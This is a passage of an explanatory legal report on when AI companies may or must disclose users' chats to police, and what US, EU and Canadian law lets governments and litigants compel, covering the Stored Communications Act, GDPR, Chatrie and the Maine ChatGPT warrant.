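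Some mistaken or doubtful referrals do become public. French prosecutors dropped the case against the man in Strasbourg, and the Brazilian farmer disputes the accusation against him. Both cases also involved arrests, so they do not show how many people had a brief, frightening visit from officers that led to no further action.

A company's own interests can affect which users it reports. Anthropic reportedly told police about a user who claimed to have an AR-15 rifle and to have the company's chief executive "in their sights". Reporting such a threat is easy to justify, but a company may take threats against its own staff more seriously than similar threats against strangers. A few news stories are not enough to establish whether it does.

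The public usually learns that a company chose not to report a user only after something terrible has happened, when police, journalists and lawyers go through the attacker's chats and find the warning signs. Florida's attorney general, for example, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University in which the accused gunman allegedly consulted ChatGPT. If OpenAI bans a user for violent writing and that user never hurts anyone, nobody investigates the chats.

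To judge OpenAI's June 2025 decision fairly, we would need to know how many harmless users had written things similar to what the Tumbler Ridge attacker wrote, because a rule that got the attacker reported to police would have got them reported too. O'Leary's letter gives no figure for how many more users the looser criteria would cover.

Even a full list of referrals and arrests would leave some uncertainty about whether referrals prevent attacks. If police take away someone's gun and no attack follows, they may have prevented one, or the person may never have meant to attack. Researchers could learn more by following every referral from a given period, including those that police closed after a phone call, and comparing the reported users with similar users whom the company banned but did not report.

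## When does privacy law let a company disclose a user on its own initiative?

In the United States, the main legal limit on referrals is the Stored Communications Act (SCA), a 1986 statute that restricts what email services and similar providers may disclose about their users. It has exceptions for emergencies and a few other situations, but courts have not settled whether it covers chatbots. In the European Union and Canada, general privacy laws apply to AI companies and set conditions for telling the police about a user.

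### Does the Stored Communications Act cover chatbots?

The SCA regulates providers of two kinds of service. An electronic communication service (ECS), such as email, lets people send or receive electronic communications. A remote computing service (RCS) offers the public computer storage or processing over a network. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) explains how a chatbot might be both, since it carries prompts and answers over the internet and saves them as a chat history.

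Section 2702 of the statute, printed in the U.S. Code as *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010), forbids both classes to "knowingly divulge" the contents of users' communications unless an exception applies. "Contents" means any information about the substance or meaning of a communication. If the SCA covers chatbots, a summary of what Heron, the invented clinic worker, told a chatbot would count as contents, as would a transcript.

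In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn argues that the SCA protects both prompts and answers. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication, even though a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries and text typed into web forms as contents, and a prompt looks much like these. She cites Stephanie Pell, a former federal prosecutor, and Richard Salgado, who used to run Google's law-enforcement team. They argue from the statute's legislative history that a prompt can be contents even if no second person receives it.

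The US government may agree. When investigators asked OpenAI in 2025 which account had entered a known prompt, their warrant application cited the SCA. Pfefferkorn reads this as a concession that the statute applies, though she admits the agent may have reused a template written for email.

The website comparison supports treating prompts as contents, but it gives less support for treating an AI company as a covered provider. In 2005, a federal court in New York held that having a website through which customers could send it information did not make the airline JetBlue an ECS. An AI company might likewise be the recipient of a prompt instead of the service that carries it. That would weaken the user's protection even if the SCA applied, because the statute lets a communication's intended recipient consent to its disclosure, and the company could then consent to its own disclosure of the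 prompt.

Treating the company as an RCS avoids this problem, but the SCA protects content held by an RCS only if the provider holds it solely to provide storage or processing to the customer and has no authority to look at it for other purposes. OpenAI may have staff review consumer chats and may use them to train models. On a literal reading, this could take Heron's chats outside the ban, while a business customer whose contract forbids training would keep more protection.

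In July 2024, a California appeals court accepted a similar argument about Snap and Meta because the companies used customers' content for their own business purposes. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, wrote that the decision upset decades of settled understanding. California's Supreme Court later agreed to review the decision, so it is weak support for any claim about chatbots.

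Before December 2026, most specialists expected courts to apply the SCA. A panel described in Perkins Coie's conference report, *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, agreed that many chatbots are probably both kinds of provider, but acknowledged that the statute's outdated definitions could lead a court to disagree. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes defining "processing services" to fit modern technology, which suggests that the existing wording leaves room for doubt.

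In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI cited the Stored Communications Act (SCA) among its reasons for keeping the attacker's chats secret. On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, found that OpenAI had failed to show that the statute applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She ordered the release of most of the chats, but not those about weapons and explosives.

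This is narrower than a ruling that the SCA does not cover ChatGPT, because OpenAI had to justify keeping the records sealed and could have failed to prove that the SCA applies even if it does. Other judges could also disagree with Corley. Still, the ruling makes it risky for AI companies to assume that the SCA covers them. OpenAI has reason to want the SCA to apply, since a law that forbids disclosure gives it grounds to refuse requests. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chats with her government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

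The argument that chats are "contents" under the Stored Communications Act (SCA) seems strong. It is less certain that AI companies hold them under the conditions the SCA requires, especially when a company can use them for training.

### If the statute does not apply

Without the SCA, no general federal privacy law would stop an AI company from voluntarily disclosing a user's chats. The company could report suspected tax fraud to the police, or send Heron's complaints about the clinic to her employer. Her protection would come from the company's terms, state privacy laws, and consumer-protection law, which can penalise a company for breaking its privacy promises.

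The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits searches by the government, and usually does not restrain a private company that acts on its own initiative. It matters more when police demand data, but even then, people can lose protection for information they share with a company, under the third-party doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* explains that the Supreme Court limited this doctrine in 2018, in a case about phone-location records.

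### The exceptions in US law

If the SCA does apply, what a company may disclose depends on the type of data and on who receives it.

| Ground | Who may receive content data | Who may receive non-content data |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | A US government body | A US government body |
| The user's consent | Anyone the consent covers | Anyone the consent covers |
| Protecting the provider's rights or property | Anyone, if the disclosure is necessary for that purpose | Anyone, if the disclosure is necessary for that purpose |
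| Evidence of a crime that the provider obtained inadvertently | A law enforcement agency | No matching exception |
| A report of child sexual abuse material | The clearinghouse NCMEC | The clearinghouse NCMEC |
| None of these | Nobody, apart from routine delivery and legal process | Anyone except a US government body |

Under the last row, the SCA would let OpenAI give Heron's name and address to her landlord but not to the county sheriff. Congress mainly wanted to limit what the government could learn about customers, and it left most commercial sharing of their records to other laws. A state law or OpenAI's own privacy promises might still forbid OpenAI from telling the landlord.

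The emergency exception is the most natural basis for referring a violent threat. It lets a company disclose communications related to an emergency if the company believes in good faith that the emergency involves danger of death or serious physical injury to someone and requires disclosure without delay. If Heron threatened a colleague, the exception would cover the threat and probably the chats that explained it, but not months of unrelated messages about her health.

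The statute does not require the danger to be imminent. The 2001 version of the exception required "immediate danger", but Congress removed the word "immediate" from the rule on content the following year. OpenAI's threshold of an "imminent and credible" risk is therefore stricter than the statute's wording, and the company could lower it somewhat without a change in the law. But a company would struggle to call a user's vague violent writing an emergency if it had waited several weeks to report it.

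Good faith protects a company that makes an honest mistake about the danger. In the Palm Beach County case, OpenAI could reasonably have believed the man's claim to own guns, even if it was false.

The emergency exception covers disclosure to a governmental entity, which the SCA defines as a federal, state or local body in the United States, so it doesn't clearly allow an American company to send chats straight to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The company could tell the FBI, which could warn its Canadian counterparts, or it could rely on the user's consent. OpenAI has promised direct contacts with Canadian police, so it presumably believes it has a legal basis for using them.

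The US attorney general must report to Congress each year on emergency disclosures to the Justice Department. According to FindLaw's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, the report must include the number of accounts involved and a summary of why providers disclosed content in investigations that ended without charges. The summaries could reveal some mistaken referrals, but they don't cover referrals made only to a local sheriff.

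The exception for a provider's rights or property covers fraud against the company itself. Anthropic could use it to share details of stolen API keys with another provider, if that were necessary to stop the theft. The exception is a poor fit for most threats of violence, because a user who plans to attack a school does not threaten the AI company's property.

AI companies would also find it hard to rely on the exception for evidence they obtained inadvertently. An engineer who saw a confession while repairing a database could plausibly have found it by accident. That is much harder to argue when a reviewer read a chat because the company had built software to look for threats.

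According to slides from a Stanford course on digital communications law, users can sue a provider over unlawful disclosure, but the provider has a defence if it relied in good faith on a court order or certain other grounds.

### When US law requires a report

Another statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, requires a provider to report child sexual abuse material as soon as reasonably possible after gaining actual knowledge of it. In 2024, Congress extended this duty to child sex trafficking and to attempts to entice a child into sexual activity.

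The provider does not have to search for such material, and it can choose how much identifying information to include in its report, such as the user's email address, IP address or location. *Closing the Reporting Gap*, a law-journal article by Van Dort, gives the maximum fine as $850,000 for a provider with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for a smaller one. Courts can impose higher fines for repeat offences.

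Van Dort points out that no US law imposes a similar general duty to report credible threats of violence. OpenAI would have committed no offence by staying silent about the Tumbler Ridge attacker, even if she had lived in the United States. Van Dort wants Congress to create a comparable reporting system for threats.

The duty to report child abuse under § 2258A depends partly on the same definitions as the SCA, because it applies to an ECS or an RCS. If a court held that an AI company was neither, the company would have no duty to report under § 2258A, although it could still report voluntarily. If a court instead held that the company was an RCS, but that the SCA's ban on disclosure didn't cover its chats because it used them for training, the duty would remain. A court that wanted to let companies disclose threats more freely would therefore have to be careful not to remove the duty to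 report child abuse as well.

### Do users consent by accepting the terms?

AI companies' terms appear to allow more disclosure than the SCA's emergency exception does. Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026 according to Constantin, covers serious harm to property as well as to people. OpenAI's policy covers any breach of the company's terms.

Suppose Heron tells Claude she will burn down her landlord's empty garage that night. Anthropic's policy would allow a referral because the fire would seriously damage property. The emergency exception would apply only if Anthropic believed the fire could kill or seriously injure someone, such as a neighbour or a firefighter. If she planned to destroy the landlord's computer files instead, the exception almost certainly would not apply.

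Anthropic could then argue that Heron had consented. The SCA allows disclosure with the "lawful consent" of the person who sent the communication, and Heron accepted the privacy policy when she opened her account. If this argument always worked, a company could use its privacy policy to permit any disclosure, and the statute's limited exceptions would hardly matter.

Courts have looked at what companies told users in their terms. In 2013, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a lawsuit over Google's scanning of Gmail messages for advertising. Google's terms mentioned screening for objectionable content, but the judge did not accept that this gave users clear notice of scanning for advertising. The following year, a federal judge in New York held that an AOL customer had consented to searches of his email on behalf of the police, because AOL had warned in its policy that it would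 cooperate with law enforcement. The same judge found that another chat service's vaguer policy did not establish such consent.

Neither case decided what an AI company may disclose voluntarily under the SCA, but they suggest that specific wording matters. Anthropic's sentence about preventing serious harm to property gives it a reasonable argument for reporting the planned fire. A clause that lets a company disclose chats over any breach of its terms is a weaker basis for consent, since few users would expect a company to send their chats to the police because they shared a password.

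Consent also doesn't cover everyone whose words a company may hold. An employee using software built on Claude may never have accepted Anthropic's consumer terms, and a child may be unable to give valid consent. Terms of service can therefore close only part of the gap between company policies and the statute, and a company that relied on them for every referral would take a considerable legal risk.

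### The European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a company to have a legal basis for every use of personal data. The same rules cover chats and account records. If Heron lived in Dublin, OpenAI would need a legal basis to send the police her messages or her name.

The GDPR allows a company to use personal data on any of six legal bases. One is protecting someone's "vital interests", which would cover disclosing a user who has a credible plan to kill a named person. Another is complying with a law that requires the disclosure. For less urgent suspicions, a company might claim a legitimate interest, meaning a justified purpose that outweighs the user's interest in privacy. The GDPR's preamble supports using this basis to report possible crimes in individual cases.

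In July 2023, in a case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company cannot, in principle, rely on legitimate interests to share information with law enforcement agencies to prevent or prosecute crime, because that purpose is unrelated to its commercial activity. The company can share the information if the law obliges it to. The ruling concerned Meta's broad use of data across its services, so a company might still defend an occasional referral, but it could not safely build a large referral programme on legitimate interests alone.

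The GDPR gives some data extra protection. Private companies generally need a specific law to authorise their use of data about criminal convictions and offences. Lawyers disagree about whether this includes suspicions, but a file describing someone as a probable attacker is at least close to data about an offence. Chats also often mention mental illness, religion or sexual orientation. To disclose such details to protect someone's life, a company must normally show that the user is incapable of consenting. A user who plans an attack is usually capable of consenting but would refuse.

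Sending the data outside Europe requires a further legal ground. French police learned of the man arrested in Strasbourg through the FBI. If OpenAI had supplied his chats to the FBI, it would have needed one legal ground for disclosing them and another for transferring them to the United States. An existing EU–US arrangement allows transfers to American companies that sign up to its privacy rules, but it does not cover transfers to the FBI. Reporting directly to French police would not require the second ground.

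Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) may be the legal duty that the Court of Justice had in mind. It requires a hosting service to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities when it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that have already happened and crimes that are likely to happen, and the threat need not be imminent. It applies to hosting services of any size, although Van Dort describes it as a duty on large online platforms.

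A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. Saved chats seem to fit this definition, but temporary chats that disappear from the user's history are a harder case. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT among the services it covers and describes complaints under a rule for hosting services. This suggests that OpenAI accepts that at least some of its products are hosting services, but the letter does not mention Article 18.

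If Article 18 applies to saved chats, European law requires more of OpenAI than American law does. The company would have to report a suspected future shooting even if the user had not named a date. It would still need to suspect an actual crime, so it would not have to report every disturbing story. Had the Tumbler Ridge attacker lived in France, the dozen employees who discussed her chats would have had to decide whether they suspected she was likely to commit a violent crime, and some of them apparently did suspect it.

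### Canada

Canada's federal privacy statute for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), allows a company to disclose a user's information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit. This includes nonviolent crimes such as fraud and theft. PIPEDA does not require the company to make these disclosures.

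PIPEDA has a separate rule for emergencies that threaten someone's life, health or security. It lets the company tell anyone who needs the information, which could include a potential victim, but the company must inform the user in writing about the disclosure without delay. A company that feared provoking a violent user would probably prefer the rule on crimes, which doesn't require it to notify the user.

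It is unclear whether OpenAI could have used either rule in June 2025. Its leaders believed there was no credible and imminent plan, so it would have been difficult for the company to claim an emergency or a crime about to happen. The employees who saw a warning of real violence might have reached a different conclusion. PIPEDA would have given OpenAI some room to act on their view, but would not have required it to.

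Canadian regulators have not ruled on AI companies' referrals to the police. In May 2026, the federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, and three provincial counterparts reported that OpenAI had broken privacy laws when it first trained ChatGPT, for example by collecting too much sensitive information. Dufresne considered the federal complaint conditionally resolved because OpenAI had agreed to make changes (Dufresne, 2026, *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*).

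One of those changes was to notify users within three months that OpenAI may review their chats and use them for training, according to CKOM, a Canadian radio station. The notice would make it harder for users to say they thought nobody could read their chats, but users would not learn from it that a reviewer might call the police. Dufresne called companies' duty to disclose risks to the authorities "a separate issue" and said Parliament might amend the law.

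British Columbia's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in June 2026 after OpenAI failed to supply information about ChatGPT's interactions with the Tumbler Ridge attacker. In September, the commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over the information, but the company asked a court to review the order, as the commissioner's office announced on 27 October (OIPC, *Newsroom*). The investigation concerns how the chatbot uses personal information in its answers, including whether those answers may influence behaviour (La Presse Canadienne, *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). Even a finding against OpenAI might therefore do little to clarify when it should contact the police.

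### Does a threat report disclose personal data?

A company that publishes a threat report discloses its users' information to everyone, including the police. Under the SCA, an IP address or online alias is non-content data, which the company may give to private recipients. A description of what someone asked the model to do is content data, even if it doesn't quote the prompts, because it conveys their meaning.

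If the SCA covers Claude, Anthropic would therefore need an exception to publish such a description. The emergency exception would not apply, because it allows disclosure only to government bodies. Anthropic could argue that it needed to expose Moonshot's alleged network to protect its own property. This argument is weaker for the consultant in Mali, whose surveillance platform threatened other people rather than Anthropic. In that case, Anthropic would probably have to rely on the user's consent to its terms, or argue that the SCA doesn't protect the chats.

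Under European law, it would matter whether readers could identify a person. The GDPR protects information about people but generally not about companies, so naming Moonshot raises no problem by itself. Leaving out a person's name does not always prevent identification. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that a press release contained personal data even though it did not name the Greek researcher whom the EU's anti-fraud office was accusing of misusing a grant. The release gave her nationality, her father's occupation and the approximate size of the grant, and a journalist worked out who she was.

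The details Anthropic published about a student in its GTG-10007 case, such as a past internship, raise the same problem. European law may not cover that publication, since the student seems to live in China and Anthropic is an American company. If Anthropic's Irish company handled the data of a student in Lyon and published the same details, it would probably be disclosing personal data. It would also be accusing an identifiable person of a crime, so it would need a strong legal basis and a good reason for including each detail. There may not be a good reason to include the internship, since security teams can usually block an attack without knowing about it.

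## What can governments and litigants force an AI company to hand over?

Police with the right legal process can obtain almost anything an AI company stores about a user. In the United States, a subpoena is usually enough to get a user's name, but getting the text of chats normally requires a search warrant. Private litigants have more trouble getting chats from the company, though they can often get them from the user. Courts have barely begun to consider demands that a company identify who typed a given piece of text.

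### Subpoenas, court orders and warrants

The Stored Communications Act (18 U.S.C. § 2703) sets out what US authorities can demand. They need stronger grounds to get more revealing data.

| Demand | What investigators need | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Relevance to an investigation; usually no judge's approval | Name, address, login times, IP addresses, length and type of service, card or bank account number |
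| Court order under § 2703(d) | "Specific and articulable facts" showing that the data is relevant and material to a criminal investigation | All of the above and other non-content data, such as detailed activity logs |
| Search warrant | Probable cause, and a judge's approval of a specific description of what police may search for | All of the above and content data |

A subpoena can expose even a user who gave a false name. If Heron had given one and paid with a gift card, police could get her IP address from OpenAI and then subpoena her internet provider, which would know whose home was using that IP address.

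The statute's wording protects chats less than the table suggests. It lets the government use a subpoena or a § 2703(d) order, if it notifies the user, to get content that is more than 180 days old or held by a remote computing service. But in 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for stored email. The ruling binds federal courts in only four states, but large providers adopted it nationwide. The protection an AI company's users get therefore depends partly on whether the company adopts the same rule.

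### Do the companies insist on a warrant?

OpenAI requires a warrant for content. Its policy, in effect since 1 January (OpenAI, 2026), also requires a demand to specify the types of data and the period it covers, and to "unambiguously identify" the accounts. Google has long required a warrant for the contents of Gmail and other stored files, and has no obvious reason to treat saved Gemini chats differently.

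xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is vaguer. Pfefferkorn quotes its policy as requiring "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which leaves open whether a subpoena could be enough for chats. The digital-rights group EFF argues that police need a warrant for chat logs, because people can reasonably expect privacy in what they ask a chatbot.

A company with a vague policy may still demand warrants in practice. The FBI used a warrant to get a known suspect's Grok prompts from xAI, according to Pfefferkorn. But the warrant is sealed, and a single case doesn't show how xAI would respond to a subpoena.

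Users can contest a demand only if they know about it. OpenAI normally tells them before it discloses anything, but if a court has imposed a gag order, it tells them only after the order expires. Until then, only OpenAI can challenge the demand, and Pfefferkorn asks whether it would do so on a user's behalf.

### The Maine warrant

In 2025, Homeland Security Investigations, a US agency, used a federal warrant in Maine to demand that OpenAI find a user from the text of their chats. The agency had been trying since 2019 to identify a suspected administrator of at least 15 child-abuse forums, according to heise's *Precedent*. The forums had at least 300,000 users and ran on Tor, a network that hides IP addresses.

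While chatting with an undercover agent on one of the forums, the administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the answers. In one prompt, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Another produced a humorous poem about the song "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump.

The agent used the two prompts as a way to identify the person on the forum, since an account with these exact exchanges probably belonged to that person. Neither prompt was evidence of a crime. The warrant to OpenAI covered the user's name, address, payment data and other conversations, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet.

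Investigators identified a suspect without relying on the spreadsheet. He had told the agent about medical examinations, years spent in Germany and his father's military service. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to advertise and distribute child sexual abuse material. The spreadsheet's contents are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's search led to the same man.

Pfefferkorn, in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, found the warrant properly limited, partly because it concerned a single user whom other evidence tied to the forums. The warrant also specified one prompt and two long answers. The answers probably narrowed the search more than the prompt did, because many people might ask about Sherlock Holmes and Q, but a chatbot rarely writes the same long poem twice.

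Even so, the warrant could have led to the wrong person. If the administrator had copied the poem from someone else's post, OpenAI would have found the account of the person who generated it. Police would need other evidence to rule this out.

### Asking for everyone who typed a phrase

Heron once asked a chatbot how much of a sedative would kill a large dog. If someone poisoned a dog near her clinic, police might ask OpenAI to name everyone who had typed that question. The list could include veterinary staff, worried owners and novelists. If 500 people had asked, OpenAI would have to expose at least 499 who hadn't poisoned the dog, and all 500 would be innocent if the poisoner had never asked a chatbot.

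In Maine, investigators already had evidence against the person whose account they wanted. In the dog case, having asked the question would be the only reason to suspect anyone on the list, which makes it hard to show probable cause for each user. Pfefferkorn gives the example of a warrant for everyone who searched for an address where a fire broke out. It could cover an arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza.

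Police could reduce the problem by asking only about users in one town during the week before the poisoning. They could also first ask for a list without names and seek a judge's approval before learning who was on it. Some subjects would remain sensitive no matter how narrow the request was. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would fight warrants based on prompts about protests or abortion.

OpenAI could argue that a request for everyone who typed a phrase does not "unambiguously identify" any account, but that requirement is the company's own, and a judge could order it to comply anyway. Pfefferkorn infers from the Maine case that OpenAI could probably produce such a list, because it found one account from its text.

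Google's experience suggests that such requests could become common. After it began answering warrants for data on everyone whose phone had been in a particular area, those warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received. Google escaped these demands by moving the data to users' devices, and OpenAI may be able to do something similar. OpenAI said in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) that it was developing encryption that would prevent even its own staff from reading users' messages.

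The closest existing equivalent is a warrant requiring Google to identify everyone who typed a particular search, and state courts have disagreed about whether those searches are private. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), a fatal arson case, Colorado's Supreme Court held that people have a privacy interest in their search history, but it still let prosecutors use the evidence because police had acted in good faith. In December 2025, the lead opinion in a Pennsylvania Supreme Court case found no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches.

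### The third-party doctrine and *Chatrie*

The Pennsylvania opinion relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court rulings, a 1976 decision that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, and a 1979 decision that applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. The Court declined to extend the doctrine to a week of phone-location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018).

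The most recent major decision on the doctrine is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a geofence warrant, which covers data on every phone in a given area at a given time. Google first gave police location data without names for 19 devices within 150 metres of the credit union. It then gave them two hours of movements for nine of those devices, including movements outside the area, and finally the names of three users. Prosecutors charged one of the three with the robbery.

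On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled by six votes to three that police conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they obtained his location data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six. She compared Google's Location History to a "personal journal" that users consult and can edit. She also likened it to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them.

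The government argued that the man had chosen to turn on Location History. Kagan replied that Google repeatedly prompted people to do so without explaining how closely it would track them. More broadly, she wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Nearly everything on a phone requires the user to choose an app or a feature, so protection could not depend on whether each one was optional.

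The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid, including whether police had shown probable cause at each step and described precisely enough what they wanted. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held the second and third steps unlawful because officers could choose which users to investigate further without returning to a judge. Police had first asked for more data on all 19 devices and cut the list to nine only because Google insisted.

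The man may still lose his case. According to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), courts will almost certainly admit the evidence because officers relied on the warrant in good faith, and nobody yet knows whether police can write a valid geofence warrant at all.

The answer could affect even a narrow reverse prompt warrant. In 2024, another federal appeals court held that geofence warrants are unconstitutional, partly because Google had to search its entire location database to answer one. OpenAI may likewise have searched many users' chats to find the account in Maine. But a computer search for an exact poem reveals nothing to police about users whose chats don't contain it, so it intrudes on them much less than a list of everyone near a credit union intrudes on the people listed.

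### Does *Chatrie* protect chat logs?

No published ruling since *Chatrie* appears to have decided whether the Fourth Amendment protects chatbot prompts. The question would become more urgent if other courts followed the December 2026 ruling that OpenAI had not shown the Stored Communications Act (SCA) applies to ChatGPT. The Constitution would then be the main reason police needed a warrant for chats.

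Saved chats fit Kagan's description of a journal quite well. People return to, continue and delete them. The woman arrested in Lee County reportedly told officers that she used AI like a diary. Best Lawyers argues that prompts deserve more protection than searches because people often write out their reasoning in them and reveal their motives. Even before *Chatrie*, members of a panel that Perkins Coie reported on had argued that users can reasonably expect privacy in their chats.

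Users might also win the vote of Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but relied on property rights instead of expectations of privacy. He noted that Google's terms called location data the user's information and let the user edit, export or delete it. Under OpenAI's terms, users similarly own their prompts and ChatGPT's answers.

The main argument against protection, as under the SCA, is that the AI company itself receives the prompt rather than passing it to someone else. In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito compared Google to the bank in the 1976 case because it used customers' information for its own business. The comparison could be stronger for an AI company that trains its models on users' chats and tells them its staff may read those chats.

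Lower courts could also limit *Chatrie* to location data, the subject of the ruling. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* notes that Alito warned the majority's reasoning might reach Google searches, while maintaining that the third-party doctrine still covers them. Pfefferkorn notes that many lower courts read *Carpenter* narrowly. TeachPrivacy, a blog on privacy law, questions the distinction between shared and unshared data, because telephones and bank accounts were also indispensable when the Court left their records unprotected.

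Rulings on legal privilege, a separate issue, give the government some support. Gibson Dunn's *AI Privilege Waivers* describes a February 2026 decision in which a federal judge in New York refused to treat a defendant's AI chats as privileged. The law firm warns that a provider's privacy policy may defeat any reasonable expectation of confidentiality. But other federal judges reached different conclusions about privilege that year, according to the New York City Bar Association. Privilege also requires more confidentiality than the Fourth Amendment does. For example, police normally need a warrant to open a letter to a friend in the post, even though the letter is not privileged.

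The argument for protecting the text of chats seems stronger. In *Warshak*, the court held that users could expect privacy in their email even though the provider had a right to look at it in some circumstances. The argument is much weaker for names and card numbers, which closely resemble the bank records in the 1976 case. So police who already knew Heron's account could probably still get her name with a subpoena. A ruling that protects chats would help her more if the police had only a piece of text, because OpenAI would have to search users' chats to find her.

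### Civil subpoenas

The SCA has no exception for civil lawsuits, so a provider it covers cannot give a litigant the contents of a user's communications without consent. A Colorado Lawyer article published before the December ruling on ChatGPT cites a 2010 decision that applied this rule to private messages on Facebook and MySpace, and predicts that courts will treat chatbots similarly. If the SCA did not cover AI companies, litigants could subpoena chats directly, subject to ordinary limits such as relevance and privilege.

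Litigants can usually get around the SCA by asking the other side for the chats. In 2008, a federal court ordered the city of Detroit to authorise the release of text messages that its pager company had stored, because the city had the right to obtain them. If Heron's landlord sued her, he could use the same reasoning to demand her chat history, since she can log in and export it.

OpenAI's civil request policy, published in April 2026, encourages this, since the company may object if a litigant has not tried it first. OpenAI accepts subpoenas from the federal court for Northern California and the Santa Clara Superior Court. Litigants elsewhere in the country must first go through a California court. OpenAI says it will notify users before disclosing their data where legally possible and appropriate, which gives them a chance to object.

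In June 2026, a user successfully objected to a subpoena for his ChatGPT records. According to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026), a lending company was suing its former president, who represented himself, and subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts and files he had used to prepare his case. A New York state judge blocked the subpoena because the law protects material that people prepare for litigation. The lender said it would appeal. That protection would not cover Heron's ordinary chats about her landlord.

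### Unmasking anonymous speakers

The SCA's ban on giving litigants content doesn't cover a user's name. But the First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so American courts, using several different tests, often require a litigant to show that a claim has some merit before they unmask the speaker.

| Case | Type of dispute | What the litigant must do |
|---|---|---|
| *Dendrite v. Doe* (New Jersey, 2001) | Online defamation | Try to notify the speaker, quote the statements and produce evidence for each part of the claim; the court then weighs the speaker's anonymity against the strength of the case and the need for the name |
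| *Doe v. Cahill* (Delaware, 2005) | Online defamation | Try to notify the speaker and produce enough evidence to survive an early request for judgment |
| *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (California, 2008) | Online defamation | Try to notify the speaker and produce basic evidence for the claim |
| *Sony Music v. Does* (federal court in New York, 2004) | Copyright infringement | Show a plausible claim, a specific request, a real need and no other way to get the name; the court also considers the user's expectation of privacy |
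| *Doe v. 2TheMart.com* (federal court in Washington State, 2001) | The speaker is a possible witness, not a defendant | Show that the information is important to a central claim and unavailable elsewhere |

Suppose Heron used ChatGPT to write an anonymous online review accusing her landlord of fraud. The landlord could sue the unknown reviewer for defamation and ask OpenAI whose account produced the text. In a California state court, he would probably need some evidence that the accusation was false, and the court should refuse his request if he merely disliked the review.

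If the SCA applies, OpenAI could also argue that naming the account that produced the review would disclose content. The landlord asks only for a name, but providing it would confirm what the user had discussed with ChatGPT.

Courts designed these tests for people who had published something, and it is unclear how the tests would apply to private chats. If Heron had only asked ChatGPT whether her landlord was committing fraud, she would have said nothing in public. She could still argue that the threat of exposure discourages people from seeking information. In 2002, Colorado's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument when it stopped police from searching a bookshop's records for a customer's purchases.

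### The New York Times and 20 million conversations

Litigants have obtained chats on a much larger scale by suing OpenAI itself. The New York Times and other publishers accuse it of infringing their copyrights and want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats, and district judge Sidney Stein upheld the order the following month. Stein accepted the inference that some users might delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

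The parties then argued over how many conversations the publishers could see. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. The demand was later reduced to a random sample of 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding business and API customers. OpenAI offered to search the sample for conversations that might contain Times articles, but says the Times refused.

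Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample on 7 November 2025. She reasoned that even chats containing nothing from the publishers' articles could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission. According to National Law Review, she considered users' privacy sufficiently protected because the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of stored logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted how the publishers could use the data.

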